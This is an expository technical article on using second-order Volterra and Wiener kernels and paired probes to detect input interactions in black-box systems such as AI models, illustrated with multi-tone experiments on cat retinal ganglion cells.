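# Second-order Volterra kernels and paired probes as tests for interactions in black-box AI models

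## What single and paired probes measure

A second-order Volterra kernel is a table of weights that describes how pairs of input values jointly affect a system's output. It is part of the Volterra series, which extends the Taylor series to systems whose output depends on past as well as present input. Electrical engineers use the series to model distortion in amplifiers and receivers, and physiologists use it to study how nerve cells combine stimuli. One way to measure the second-order kernel is to give the system two inputs together, then each alone, and compare the responses. This comparison is possible for any system that accepts chosen inputs and returns outputs, including a trained AI model. Changing one word or image patch at a time can miss effects that depend on two of them. But words and patches are discrete, and a model's response to them may not be smooth, so how much of the engineering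 theory carries over is unclear.

A *black box* is a system that an investigator studies only through its inputs and outputs. *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System* (Miller, Vildavski and Norcia, 2008) calls neural networks the most extreme example of black-box modelling, because a network can reproduce its data almost perfectly while its parameters, scattered across the whole network, remain obscure.

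### Two inputs, four responses

Testing starts from a *baseline*, the reference input from which the tester makes changes. It might be a blank screen, a prompt with every word masked, or the full prompt. A *single probe* changes one input and leaves the rest at the baseline. A *paired probe* compares changing two inputs together with changing each alone and changing neither. Those four responses give the *interaction*:

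$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The last term adds back the baseline response, which the first term includes once and the two middle terms subtract twice. Without this correction, any system with a non-zero baseline response would appear to have an interaction.

In the function $f = 2a + 3b + 4ab$, $a$ and $b$ are each 0 (absent) or 1 (present). With both absent, the output is 0. Adding $a$ alone gives 2, adding $b$ alone gives 3, and adding both gives 9. The separate effects sum to 5, so the interaction is the remaining 4, which is the coefficient on $ab$.

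The test can also start with both inputs present. Removing $a$ lowers the output from 9 to 3, a drop of 6, and removing $b$ lowers it from 9 to 2, a drop of 7. These drops include the interaction, since 6 is 2 + 4 and 7 is 3 + 4, but the tester can't tell from either drop alone how much of it is interaction. The two drops add up to 13, more than the entire output, because each includes the same 4. Removing both inputs supplies the missing response, and the formula gives 0 − 3 − 2 + 9 = 4, the same interaction as from the empty baseline. From a mixed baseline, with one input present and the other absent, the interaction has the same size but the opposite sign.

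None of this requires a smooth function. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), a paper on detecting interactions in machine-learning models, arrives at the same quantity from calculus by placing four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, with one feature varying along each side. When the rectangle is small, the difference between the changes along two opposite sides, divided by the rectangle's area, approximates the mixed partial derivative. When the rectangle is large, as it must be for a word that is either in the prompt or not, a non-zero difference still rules out describing those four responses as a sum of separate effects, and the size of the difference measures the departure from such a sum.

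An interaction depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the baseline response is 1, the two single probes give 2 and 3, and the paired probe gives 6. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because one probe doubles the output and the other triples it, whether applied alone or together. An interaction in a model's probabilities may therefore be different, or absent, in its log probabilities.

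### What single probes miss

Single probes gave an incomplete answer in the example above, and they can also miss the effect of the inputs entirely. Suppose the output is 1 only when both inputs are present, the logical AND, $f = ab$. From an empty baseline, adding $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, so a tester who tries each input in turn concludes that the function ignores both. Adding both at once gives an output of 1, and the interaction is 1.

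Starting from the full input solves this problem, since removing either input turns the output off. But removing a single input then has no effect for the logical OR, $f = a + b - ab$, whose output is 1 when at least one input is present. The remaining input keeps the output at 1, and only removing both brings it to 0. The interaction is −1, and the negative sign means that the inputs are redundant, because the second adds less once the first is present. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), which uses logic gates to check methods for scoring the importance of inputs, accounts for this redundancy in its scoring by treating any one positive input as enough to explain an OR gate's output of 1.

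*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) produced the OR case in image classifiers too, by running two optimisations at once to generate two image features. Each optimisation pushed the output towards a fixed value and added a penalty if removing its feature changed the output while the other feature was present. When both succeed, either feature is enough to produce that output. A fair explanation should credit the two equally, but a test that removes one feature at a time credits neither. Because the features were constructed, the result shows that a network can behave this way, but not how often networks do.

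Running single probes from both the empty and full baselines works for two inputs but can fail for four. Suppose the output is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both present or $c$ and $d$ are both present, and 0 otherwise. Adding any one input to the empty baseline leaves the output at 0, and removing any one input from the full baseline leaves it at 1 because the other pair is still complete. Single probes therefore miss all four inputs, even though each one matters. Paired probes can detect them. For example, adding $a$ and $b$ to the empty baseline changes the output to 1, and removing $a$ and $c$ from the full baseline changes it to 0.

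Parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are present, causes a different kind of failure, though discussions of interactions tend to confuse the two. Flipping any single input changes the output from every baseline, so a single probe always detects a change. But the *average* effect of each input is zero. With two inputs, adding $a$ switches the output on if $b$ is absent and off if $b$ is present, so the changes cancel over both settings of $b$. A tester who varies all the inputs at random and compares the average output with and without $a$ will find no difference.

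| Function | Change on adding $a$ to the empty baseline | Change on removing $a$ from the full input | Average effect of adding $a$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If each input is written as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1, every function of the inputs has a unique expansion as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) sets out. These products are uncorrelated when all input settings are equally likely. Parity of two inputs, with its output also written as −1 or +1, is the product of the two inputs (up to an overall sign), so its first-order coefficients are exactly zero.

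The *influence* of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the output when the other inputs are random. For an output of −1 or +1, *The Banach-Butterfly Invariant* (2026) gives the influence as the sum of the squared coefficients on every product that contains the input, so the terms cannot cancel. Parity's first-order coefficients are all zero, but as *Strong Contraction and Influences in Tail Spaces* (2014) notes, every input has the maximum influence of 1.

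Paired probes can miss three-way interactions, just as single probes can miss an AND of two inputs. If the output needs three inputs at once, $f = abc$, then every single and paired probe from an empty baseline returns zero. Detecting this interaction requires a third difference, which is the response to all three inputs, minus the responses to the three pairs, plus the responses to the three single inputs, minus the baseline response. A term's *order* is the number of input values multiplied together in it, and each further order adds more combinations to try.

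### The Volterra series and the two-pulse experiment

The two inputs can also be one signal at two different moments, which is the setting in which the theory developed. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra introduced the series in 1887. Norbert Wiener, at MIT, was the first to apply it to the theory of systems, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Volterra series*. In a restricted wartime report in 1942, he analysed the effect of radar noise on a nonlinear receiver, and in his 1958 book, *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*, he developed a version of the series for random inputs. His MIT colleagues Y. W. Lee and Martin Schetzen then worked out simpler ways to measure the terms.

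For a signal $x$ sampled at regular time steps, the series for the output $y$, up to second order, is

$$y(t) = h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} h_1(i)\,x(t-i) + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} h_2(i,j)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j).$$

The constant $h_0$ is the output at rest. The first-order kernel $h_1(i)$ weights the input from $i$ steps ago, and the second-order kernel $h_2(i,j)$ weights the product of the inputs from $i$ and $j$ steps ago. The *memory* $L$ is the number of time steps whose inputs can still affect the output. *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* (Franz and Schölkopf, 2006) describes the Volterra series as a Taylor series with memory.

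The kernel $h_2$ is symmetric by convention, so $h_2(i,j) = h_2(j,i)$. The product of two input values is the same in either order, so only the sum of the two entries affects the output, and engineers split that sum evenly between them. A diagonal entry, with $i = j$, multiplies the square of one input value and so describes how the response to a single pulse departs from a straight line as the pulse grows. An off-diagonal entry multiplies the product of two different input values and so describes how those inputs interact.

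The earlier example fits this form if $a$ is the current input and $b$ is the one before it. Then $h_1(0) = 2$, $h_1(1) = 3$, and the interaction of 4 splits into $h_2(0,1) = 2$ and $h_2(1,0) = 2$. Some writers, such as Miller and colleagues, avoid the split by summing only the pairs with $i \le j$, which makes the entry 4. When published kernels differ by a factor of two, this difference in convention is often the only reason.

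To measure an off-diagonal entry, start with one pulse of height $A$ at time $s_1$ and zero input otherwise. A product $x(t-i)\,x(t-j)$ is non-zero only when both factors pick out the pulse, which forces $i = j = t - s_1$. Writing $p$ for the delay $t - s_1$, the response is

$$h_0 + A\,h_1(p) + A^2 h_2(p,p).$$

The only second-order terms in the response to a single pulse are diagonal, because the input has no other non-zero value for the pulse to multiply. Making the pulse taller or repeating the test doesn't change this. At height 1 the response contains the sum $h_1(p) + h_2(p,p)$, and separating the two terms requires a second pulse height.

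Now add a second pulse, of height $B$ at time $s_2$, and write $q$ for $t - s_2$. The response becomes

$$h_0 + A\,h_1(p) + B\,h_1(q) + A^2 h_2(p,p) + B^2 h_2(q,q) + 2AB\,h_2(p,q).$$

The 2 appears because both $h_2(p,q)$ and $h_2(q,p)$ contribute. Subtract the response to each pulse alone and add back the resting output $h_0$. Everything cancels except the last term:

$$I = 2AB\,h_2(p,q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_2(p,q) = \frac{I}{2AB}.$$

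This is the paired probe with pulses instead of words. Schetzen (1963) derived the result for unit pulses in *Statistical Communication Theory*, an MIT progress report, using the identity $2x_1x_2 = (x_1+x_2)^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. He credited the basic observation to an earlier report by D. A. George. His formula has three responses instead of four because his series has no constant term.

A single pair of pulses yields a series of values, because both delays grow together as time passes while the gap between them stays fixed. The recorded response therefore traces a line through the table parallel to the diagonal, which Miller and colleagues call a slice. The gap identifies the interaction, and the curve along the slice gives its time course. Slices get shorter as the gap widens, since the first pulse must still affect the system when the second arrives. Repeating the experiment for every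 gap shorter than the system's memory fills in the whole off-diagonal part of the table.

If a system's behavior does not change over time, the response to the second pulse alone is the response to the first, shifted, so one recording serves for both. A pair of pulses three steps apart likewise has the same effect whenever it occurs. The same algebra applies to the words of a prompt. *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems* (2021) describes a system with finite memory as a function of $L$ numbers, and *Sparse Volterra and Polynomial Regression Models* (2011) treats the Volterra series as a special case of polynomial regression, in which the $L$ variables can be anything and the index need not be time. But two words three places apart may interact differently at the start of a prompt than at the end, so in general each pair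 of positions needs its own measurement.

The derivation is exact only if the series stops at second order. If there is a third-order kernel $h_3$, the interaction has two more terms, $3A^2B\,h_3(p,p,q)$ and $3AB^2\,h_3(p,q,q)$. The measured $I$ is still the true interaction of those two pulses at those heights, but it no longer equals $2AB$ times a kernel entry. For systems that accept negative input, Schetzen's remedy is to repeat the experiment with every pulse inverted and average the two results, which cancels all the odd orders. This does not work for text, because a word has no negative. Changing the pulse heights also helps separate the terms, because they grow at different rates.

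He also extended the method to higher orders. Measuring a single slice of a kernel of order $p$ requires the responses to every non-empty combination of $p$ pulses. That is $2^p - 1$ responses before any reduction from time shifts, or three for a pair, seven for a triple and fifteen for four. The number of distinct entries in a symmetric kernel also grows, and Miller and colleagues estimate it as roughly $L^p/p!$ for a memory of $L$ steps. With a memory of 100 steps, a symmetric second-order kernel has 5,050 distinct entries.

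### Wiener's rearrangement for random inputs

Measuring one pair at a time is slow. The alternative is to drive the system with random noise, in which every pair of delays occurs over and over in every combination of values, and to disentangle the effects afterwards by computation. (A further method, multi-tone probing, uses several frequencies at once.)

The terms of the Volterra series overlap under random input. The square of a fluctuating signal has a positive average, so part of the second-order term looks like a constant. The cube of a signal rises and falls with the signal, so part of the third-order term looks first-order. An experimenter who estimates the terms one by one will attribute part of one term's effect to another term's kernel.

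Wiener removed the overlap by rearranging the series. Let the input be white Gaussian noise: independent values from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $P$, the *power* of the noise. From each term, subtract whatever the lower-order terms can already account for. At second order the result is

$$G_2(t) = \sum_{i,j} k_2(i,j)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j) \;-\; P\sum_i k_2(i,i),$$

where the subtraction brings the average to zero. At third order the correction is a first-order term proportional to $P$. The terms that result are uncorrelated with each other, and their weights $k_0, k_1, k_2, \dots$ are the *Wiener kernels*. Because nothing overlaps, an experimenter can estimate each one without knowing the rest. Stopping the series at a given order also gives the smallest mean squared error that any Volterra series of that order can achieve on this noise.

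Lee and Schetzen (1961), in *Statistical Communication Theory*, another of the MIT progress reports, turned this into a recipe. Record the noise and the output, multiply the output by the input at two earlier moments, and average over time:

$$k_2(i,j) = \frac{1}{2P^2}\,\overline{\,y(t)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j)\,}.$$

The bar denotes the time average. On the diagonal, the experimenter first subtracts the mean output. The product of the two inputs is positive when their signs agree and negative when they differ, so the average is positive if the output tends to be higher when the signs agree. The divisor includes $P^2$ because each input contributes its variance, and 2 because the kernel contains each pair twice.

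One recording serves for every pair of delays and, with similar formulas, for every order, a simplicity that Lee and Schetzen rightly advertised. But according to Franz and Schölkopf, the averages need several tens of thousands of input–output pairs to settle, and the estimates get noisier at longer delays. The method becomes infeasible at higher orders. A fifth-order kernel on an input of 256 numbers has about $10^{12}$ coefficients, of which about $10^{10}$ would need separate measurement. Fitting all the coefficients together by least squares is far more accurate than cross-correlation and does not need Gaussian input, but it requires a matrix with as many rows as there are coefficients.

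Even when both describe the same system perfectly, a Volterra kernel describes its behaviour around the baseline, while a Wiener kernel describes its average behaviour under a particular noise. The Volterra kernel's entries do not depend on how the system is tested. If the system has no terms above second order, the first- and second-order Volterra and Wiener kernels agree and only the constants differ. This agreement no longer holds when higher-order terms are present.

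Let $u$ and $v$ be the input at two different moments, and let the output be $uv - \tfrac{1}{3}u^3v$. The Volterra entry for the pair is 1/2, half the coefficient of $uv$. For the same system, the Lee–Schetzen formula gives $(1 - P)/2$, where $P$ is the power of the input noise. Weak noise gives nearly 1/2, noise of power 1 gives zero, and stronger noise gives a negative number. The result depends on $P$ because the second-order Wiener kernel includes the part of the fourth-order term that behaves like a product of two inputs, and stronger noise more often reaches the large values at which that term dominates. Van Opstal's worked exercises in *Auditory System and Gaze Control* show the same dependence on $P$, with the fourth-order Wiener term containing a second-order correction with the factor $6P$.

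So two laboratories can publish second-order Wiener kernels of opposite sign for the same system and both be right. Franz and Schölkopf also warn that, because the fit is good only on average, the actual response to an input the noise rarely produces may differ drastically from the prediction. If the test prompts consist of random words, an ordinary English sentence is such an input.

### What the approximation theorem promises

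The usual justification for describing a system with a Volterra series is a theorem that goes back to Maurice Fréchet in 1910 and is related to the result that polynomials can approximate any continuous curve on a closed interval. *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) states a typical version. The system must be causal (no response to future input), time-invariant and continuous (a small enough change in input makes only a small change in output). The inputs must cover a finite stretch of time and form a compact set, which means roughly that for any tolerance, some finite list of sample inputs comes within that tolerance of every input in the set. Under these conditions, for any margin of error, some finite Volterra series stays within that margin of the system's output for every input in the set and every moment in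 the interval.

Boyd and Chua considered these conditions too restrictive, since they exclude even a periodic signal that never stops. They replaced them with *fading memory*, the requirement that inputs matter less the further back they are in time. For systems with fading memory, the approximation holds for all time if the inputs are bounded and, in continuous time, their rate of change is also limited.

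Their counterexample is a device that outputs the highest value it has received so far. After one pulse of height 1, its output stays at 1 forever, whereas any finite Volterra series eventually returns to its resting value, so no choice of kernels keeps the error below one half. A saturating amplifier is a milder case. It is linear up to a threshold and flat beyond it, and it has no exact Volterra series for inputs that cross the threshold, because a series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs. However, a polynomial can approximate it as closely as desired.

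The theorem does not give the number of terms in the approximating series, which may need order 2 or order 40, and the proof does not help find the series from data. Boyd and Chua wrote of their stronger version, "we know of no general procedure, based only on input/output measurements."

For two-state inputs, an exact expansion always exists, because a polynomial with one coefficient for each subset of inputs can fit any function. With 100 words that a tester can keep or delete, that polynomial has $2^{100}$ coefficients, about $10^{30}$, of which 4,950 belong to pairs. Stopping at pairs assumes that the coefficients for larger subsets are small. Miller and colleagues describe how experimenters usually check such an assumption afterward, by reconstructing the responses to a long and varied input and comparing them with the measured ones. They add that even close agreement does not guarantee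 accurate predictions for untested inputs.

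## Cat retinal ganglion cells probed with eight frequencies at once

Experimenters can measure a second-order kernel with paired pulses, random noise or *multi-tone probing*. In multi-tone probing, they drive a system with several frequencies at once and look for interactions in its response at the sums and differences of those frequencies. Between 1977 and 1980, Jonathan Victor, Robert Shapley and Bruce Knight used this method on the cat's retinal ganglion cells, the nerve cells that carry the eye's output to the brain. In 1966, Enroth-Cugell and Robson had divided these cells into X cells, which respond to fine patterns almost linearly, and Y cells, which do not. The Y cells gave the clearest physiological case of a second-order response that measuring only the first-order response would miss.

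### Choosing the frequencies

Victor and Shapley (1979), in *The Nonlinear Pathway of Y Ganglion Cells in the Cat Retina*, recorded impulses from single optic tract fibres of anaesthetised cats. The cats faced a screen of vertical stripes, a *grating*, whose brightness rose and fell smoothly from left to right. The stripes stayed in place while a signal varied their contrast over time. When the signal was zero, the screen was a uniform grey, which served as the baseline. When it was negative, the bright and dark stripes changed places. The signal was a sum of eight sinusoids of equal strength $a$:

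$$s(t) = a\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sin(2\pi f_j t), \qquad f_j = \frac{2^{\,j+2}-1}{32.768}\ \text{Hz}.$$

The eight sinusoids complete 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511 and 1023 cycles in 32.768 seconds, after which the stimulus repeats. Their frequencies run from 0.214 to 31.2 Hz, each about twice the one before.

A linear system driven by these eight frequencies produces output at the same eight and nowhere else. A second-order term multiplies the inputs in pairs, and a product of two sinusoids is a combination of two others:

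$$2\sin A \sin B = \cos(A-B) - \cos(A+B).$$

Each pair of inputs produces output at the sum and the difference of its frequencies. A sinusoid multiplied by itself produces output at twice its frequency, plus a constant. Eight inputs therefore give 28 sums, 28 differences and 8 doubled frequencies, or 64 second-order frequencies. The experimenter can tell these apart only if they all differ from one another and from the input frequencies. Inputs at 1, 2 and 3 Hz would not work, because output at 3 Hz could come from the third input or from the sum of the other two.

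The numerators prevent such coincidences. All eight are odd, and the sum or difference of two odd numbers is even, so no second-order frequency falls on an input frequency. Each numerator is also one less than a power of two, and the smallest of those powers is 8. The difference between two numerators is therefore a multiple of 8, and their sum is 2 less than a multiple of 8, so no sum equals a difference. Two different pairs also can't share a sum or a difference, because the binary form of $2^m + 2^n$ or $2^m - 2^n$ determines $m$ and $n$.

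This arrangement makes the subtraction in the paired probe unnecessary. A system whose behaviour does not change over time responds to a single sinusoid only at multiples of its frequency. Except for a few coincidences at the eighth multiple and above, these multiples do not coincide with the sums and differences of that frequency with the others. The responses to the first input only, the second only and neither are then all zero at $f_j + f_k$ and $f_j - f_k$, so any response to both inputs at those frequencies is the interaction. But a single sinusoid can produce a response at twice its own frequency, which corresponds to the diagonal of the kernel.

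### The frequency kernels

To extract the responses, Victor and Shapley multiplied the train of impulses $r(t)$ by an oscillation at the frequency of interest and averaged:

$$K_1(f_j) = 2\,\big\langle r(t)\,e^{-2\pi i f_j t}\big\rangle,$$

$$K_2(f_j, \pm f_k) = 2\,\big\langle r(t)\,e^{-2\pi i (f_j \pm f_k) t}\big\rangle \quad (j \neq k), \qquad K_2(f_j, f_j) = 4\,\big\langle r(t)\,e^{-2\pi i\, 2f_j t}\big\rangle.$$

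These averages are the frequency counterpart of the Lee–Schetzen formula, which uses time delays. Each result is a complex number whose magnitude is the size of the response in impulses per second and whose angle gives its timing. The doubled frequencies have a factor of 4 because squaring a sum yields each cross product twice and each square once, which makes the doubled components half as large as the others. Victor and Shapley did not divide by the strength of the input, so their kernels are response sizes, and a linear system's $K_1$ doubles when the contrast doubles.

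Fourth-order terms can land on second-order frequencies. For example, 7 + 7 + 31 − 15 is 30, which is also 15 + 15. To separate the two responses, Victor and Shapley presented each stimulus eight times and reversed the sign of a different selection of sinusoids each time. They took the selections from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows (*Receptive Field Mechanisms of Cat X and Y Retinal Ganglion Cells*, 1979). Reversing sinusoid 15 does not affect the second-order response at 30, because 15 enters twice and the two reversals cancel. The fourth-order response contains 15 and 31 once each, so it changes sign when only one of them is reversed. That happens in four of the eight presentations, so the fourth-order response averages to zero. For a second-order response at the sum of two different input frequencies, they undid the known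 sign change before averaging.

Victor and Shapley describe this as removing fourth-order interactions from the second-order kernel, but one kind remains. The combination 15 + 31 + 63 − 63 always equals 15 + 31, and because 63 enters twice, reversing the sign of that component changes nothing. No choice of frequencies or signs can separate this contribution from the second-order response. The same kind of contribution made the Wiener kernel in the earlier example depend on the power of the noise. The frequency kernel is therefore closer to a Wiener kernel than to a Volterra kernel, and it depends on the stimulus used to measure it. *Nonlinear analysis with an arbitrary stimulus ensemble* (Victor and Knight, 1979) gives the general theory, in which each choice of random stimulus has its own series of uncorrelated terms and Wiener's series is one case.

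The eight presentations lasted 40 seconds each, so 5 minutes and 20 seconds of recording gave all 8 first-order and 64 second-order values at one contrast. Recording each of the 28 frequency pairs separately for 40 seconds would have taken nearly 19 minutes. The experimenters pointed a photocell at the screen to check that the display added no sum or difference frequencies. They also ran the analysis on electronic circuits with known nonlinearities and got the expected kernels.

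### A response without a null position

If a cell adds up light linearly, it doesn't respond when the stripes are at a certain position, because brightening on one side of its receptive field (the part of the scene it responds to) cancels darkening on the other. The experimenters found this *null position* by moving the stripes while listening to the cell's impulses over a loudspeaker, and stopping where the rhythm vanished. The *peak position*, where the first-order response is largest, is a quarter of a stripe cycle away.

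In one Y cell, tested with broad stripes and a contrast of 0.05 per sinusoid, the first-order response reached 40 impulses per second at the peak position and fell to 3 or less, within the noise, after the quarter-cycle shift. The second-order response hardly changed at any pair of frequencies. Measuring only the first-order response after the shift would therefore have missed the cell's strong response to the pattern.

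A single sinusoid at the null position would still have revealed a response if the experimenter had looked for it at twice the input frequency. Enroth-Cugell and Robson had already found that no position of a contrast-reversing grating silences a Y cell. So the null result shows only that a first-order measurement misses the response. Pairs of frequencies were needed to work out how the response arises.

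The two cell types differed consistently across 50 X cells and 70 Y cells. In a representative X cell, the second-order response was at most a fifth of the first-order response at any stripe width, and in some X cells it was negligible. In a representative Y cell, broad stripes produced mostly first-order responses, but fine stripes produced second-order responses up to three times as large as the first-order ones, and up to ten times as large in other Y cells.

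### From the null position to a hundred subunits

Shifting the stripes changes the total light falling on any one region. If a Y cell summed the light over its whole receptive field and then transformed the total nonlinearly, its second-order response would change with the stripes' position, as its first-order response does. Victor and Shapley concluded that the nonlinearity must act earlier, in many small *subunits* scattered over the receptive field. Each subunit sums the light in its own area and transforms the result, and the ganglion cell then adds up the outputs. Wherever the stripes fall, some subunits lie on a stripe and others on the boundary between two, so the sum of their outputs stays about the same.

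If $M$ subunits lie at random positions, the second-order response should vary by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{M}$ as the stripes move. The measured variation was about 0.1, which gives $M \approx 100$. Victor and Shapley call this a rough estimate, sensitive to measurement error and to the details of the nonlinearity. It also assumes random positions. Evenly spaced subunits would give a steadier total, even if there were fewer of them.

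The number of subunits needed to explain a position-independent response also depends on the shape of the nonlinearity. If two subunits are a quarter-cycle apart in the stripe pattern, and each squares a signal proportional to the cosine of its angle in the stripe cycle, their contributions are proportional to $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$. Because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, their sum is the same at every position. Two squaring subunits could therefore produce the same position-independent response as a hundred, but only at one stripe width, because at any other width they would not be a quarter-cycle apart. If the subunits take absolute values instead, $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$ varies between 1 and 1.41, so two are not enough even at that width. The Y cell's second-order response was almost independent of position at several stripe widths, and its nonlinearity was closer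 to an absolute value than to a square, so a large number of subunits remains the natural explanation.

Another comparison showed that the interaction in these kernels is between frequencies within a small area. A single bar over the centre of a Y cell's receptive field gave a first-order response of 17 impulses per second, and a grating with stripes of similar width near its null position gave 3. Their second-order responses were nearly identical, so the grating's second-order response did not come from distant stripes affecting each other. To test for interactions between separate areas, Shapley and Victor, in *Nonlinear spatial summation and the contrast gain control of cat retinal ganglion cells* (1979), used a paired probe in space, stimulating the centre of the receptive field alone, the periphery alone and the two together.

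### The sandwich model

Victor and Shapley modelled the nonlinear pathway as a *sandwich* of a linear filter $L_1$, a static nonlinearity and a second linear filter $L_2$. A static nonlinearity is one whose output depends only on its input at that instant. The filter $L_1$ represents the processing inside a subunit, and $L_2$ represents the processing after the subunits' outputs come together. The model predicts

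$$K_2(F_1, F_2) = b\,L_1(F_1)\,L_1(F_2)\,L_2(F_1+F_2),$$

where $b$ is a constant that depends on the nonlinearity and the strength of the stimulus. For a squaring device the formula follows directly. The first filter scales each sinusoid according to its own frequency, the squaring multiplies them and produces output at the sum, and the second filter scales that output according to the new frequency. For a difference frequency, $F_2$ is negative.

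The formula lets the experimenter tell the two filters apart. In the recordings, the kernel was large only when neither input frequency was close to zero. Without $L_1$, it would depend only on $F_1 + F_2$, so $L_1$ must favour intermediate frequencies. The peak among the difference frequencies was usually smaller than the peak among the sum frequencies. Without $L_2$, each pair of inputs would give equally large responses at its sum and at its difference, so this suggests that $L_2$ slightly favours higher frequencies. A single sinusoid could not have established either result, because it measures only the diagonal, $b\,L_1(F)^2 L_2(2F)$, where either filter could cause a low value.

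For a typical Y cell, Victor and Shapley fitted the values of both filters at 20 frequencies to the measured kernel. The predicted and measured values differed by less than 1 impulse per second on average. Second-order measurements cannot be used to determine whether a delay occurs before or after the nonlinearity, because a delay of $\tau$ before it multiplies $L_1(F_1)L_1(F_2)$ by $e^{-2\pi i(F_1+F_2)\tau}$, and the same delay after it multiplies $L_2(F_1+F_2)$ by the same factor.

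They used the same logic to find out why broader stripes shifted the second-order response towards higher frequencies. The doubled 1.9 Hz input and the difference between 7.8 and 3.9 Hz have almost the same output frequency, so $L_2$ must affect them alike, but the two responses changed very differently with stripe width. The responses at the sum and difference of 7.8 and 3.9 Hz come from the same inputs, and they changed in similar ways even though their output frequencies differ by a factor of three. The effect of stripe width therefore depends mainly on the input frequencies and comes from $L_1$.

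Victor and Shapley suggested that the subunits were bipolar cells, which pass signals from the photoreceptors towards the ganglion cells, and that the nonlinearity arose among the amacrine cells, which link neighbouring pathways. They noted that only recordings from those cells could prove this. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* (2015) later identified individual subunits in the primate retina that match the known wiring of bipolar cells. But *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (2026) reports that horizontal cells, which lie earlier in the retina, also sum light nonlinearly. A good fit to a sandwich model shows the order of the operations but not which cells perform them.

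### A kernel that changes with the strength of the probe

The second-order response at first grew roughly in proportion to contrast and then more slowly, whereas a true quadratic nonlinearity would quadruple the response when contrast doubled. Victor and Shapley measured the total power (the sum of the squared response sizes) at each order in a Y cell at two contrasts. The last column gives the ratio that a pure term of each order would produce.

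| Order | Power at contrast 0.025 | Power at contrast 0.05 | Ratio | Ratio for a pure term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 17.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Second | 198.5 | 602.5 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Third | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 64 |
| Fourth | 49.2 | 151.6 | 3.1 | 256 |

The first-order power grew almost as it would in a linear system, and the third-order power was probably all noise. The second- and fourth-order powers both roughly tripled. This pattern fits a rectifier, which responds equally to increases and decreases, of the form $|x|^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ a little below 1. Victor and Shapley give 0.87 for these data, but tripling the power multiplies the response by about 1.75, and $2^\alpha = 1.75$ gives 0.81. The difference does not affect their conclusion, since both values are far from 2.

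The cell's average firing rate was a separate check. Rectification, like squaring, adds a constant to the output, so a flickering pattern should raise the average rate as the second-order response grows. The rate did follow this pattern, and with fine stripes it stayed roughly level up to a contrast of 0.05 and rose only when the second-order responses became distinguishable from the noise.

Enroth-Cugell and Freeman (1987) later fitted a model to Y cells, usually with an exponent of 1.4 or 1.5. Their model also includes a mechanism that adjusts the cell's sensitivity to contrast, so the two exponents do not describe quite the same thing. *The iso-response method* (2012) points out that contrast-reversing gratings are better at detecting a nonlinearity than at determining its shape.

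A sharp rectifier has no second-order Volterra kernel at the baseline. For $f(x) = |x|$ and a probe of strength $h > 0$, the second difference is $f(h) + f(-h) - 2f(0) = 2h$. Dividing by $h^2$ to estimate the second derivative gives $2/h$, which grows without limit as the probe gets weaker. The uniform grey screen puts the subunits at the corner of this function, $x = 0$. In the Y cell above, the second-order response divided by the square of the contrast falls by more than half when the contrast doubles (1.75/4 is 0.44). The interaction is easy to measure at every contrast, but a kernel estimated at one contrast does not predict the response at another. A model with only pairs of inputs would also leave out part of the response, since the fourth-order power is a quarter as large as the second-order power.

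### An X cell whose interaction the second-order kernel misses

The Y cell's interactions produce output at sums and differences of the input frequencies, but Shapley and Victor (1978) had found in *The Effect of Contrast on the Transfer Properties of Cat Retinal Ganglion Cells* that frequencies can also interact without producing any output there. They varied the contrast over an eightfold range and measured the first-order kernel. In a linear cell, every response would grow eightfold and keep its timing. In a typical Y cell, the response at 0.5 Hz grew about threefold and the response at 15 Hz more than twentyfold, and the responses at 1 Hz and above came earlier in the cycle. The same effect was weaker in X cells, with an average advance at 8 Hz of 25 degrees in nine X cells, compared with 50 degrees in eighteen Y cells.

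One X cell had a large contrast effect but a negligible second-order response. The cell looked almost linear from its second-order kernel, but its response to any given frequency depended on contrast in a way that is impossible for a linear system.

Third-order terms explain how this is possible. For a system with nothing above third order, the measured first-order kernel has the form

$$K_1(f_j) = a_j\,g_1(f_j) + \tfrac{3}{2}\,a_j\sum_{k\neq j} a_k^2\,g_3(f_j, f_k, -f_k) + \tfrac{3}{4}\,a_j^3\,g_3(f_j, f_j, -f_j),$$

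where $a_j$ is the strength of the sinusoid at $f_j$, and $g_1$ and $g_3$ are the first- and third-order Volterra kernels written in terms of frequency. In the middle term, sinusoid $k$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Its frequency cancels, and the interaction between $j$ and $k$ appears at $f_j$ itself, mixed with the ordinary first-order response.

This term does not appear in the second-order kernel, but a paired probe can detect it. If the experimenter presents $f_j$ alone, $f_k$ alone and both together, and reads the output at $f_j$ each time, the interaction is exactly $\tfrac{3}{2}a_j a_k^2\,g_3(f_j, f_k, -f_k)$. Shapley and Victor ran a version of this test on two Y cells. They kept seven sinusoids at a contrast of 0.025 and raised the eighth to 0.20. The responses to the weak sinusoids shifted in time even though their contrast had not changed, and the shift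 was greatest when the strong sinusoid was between 4 and 15 Hz.

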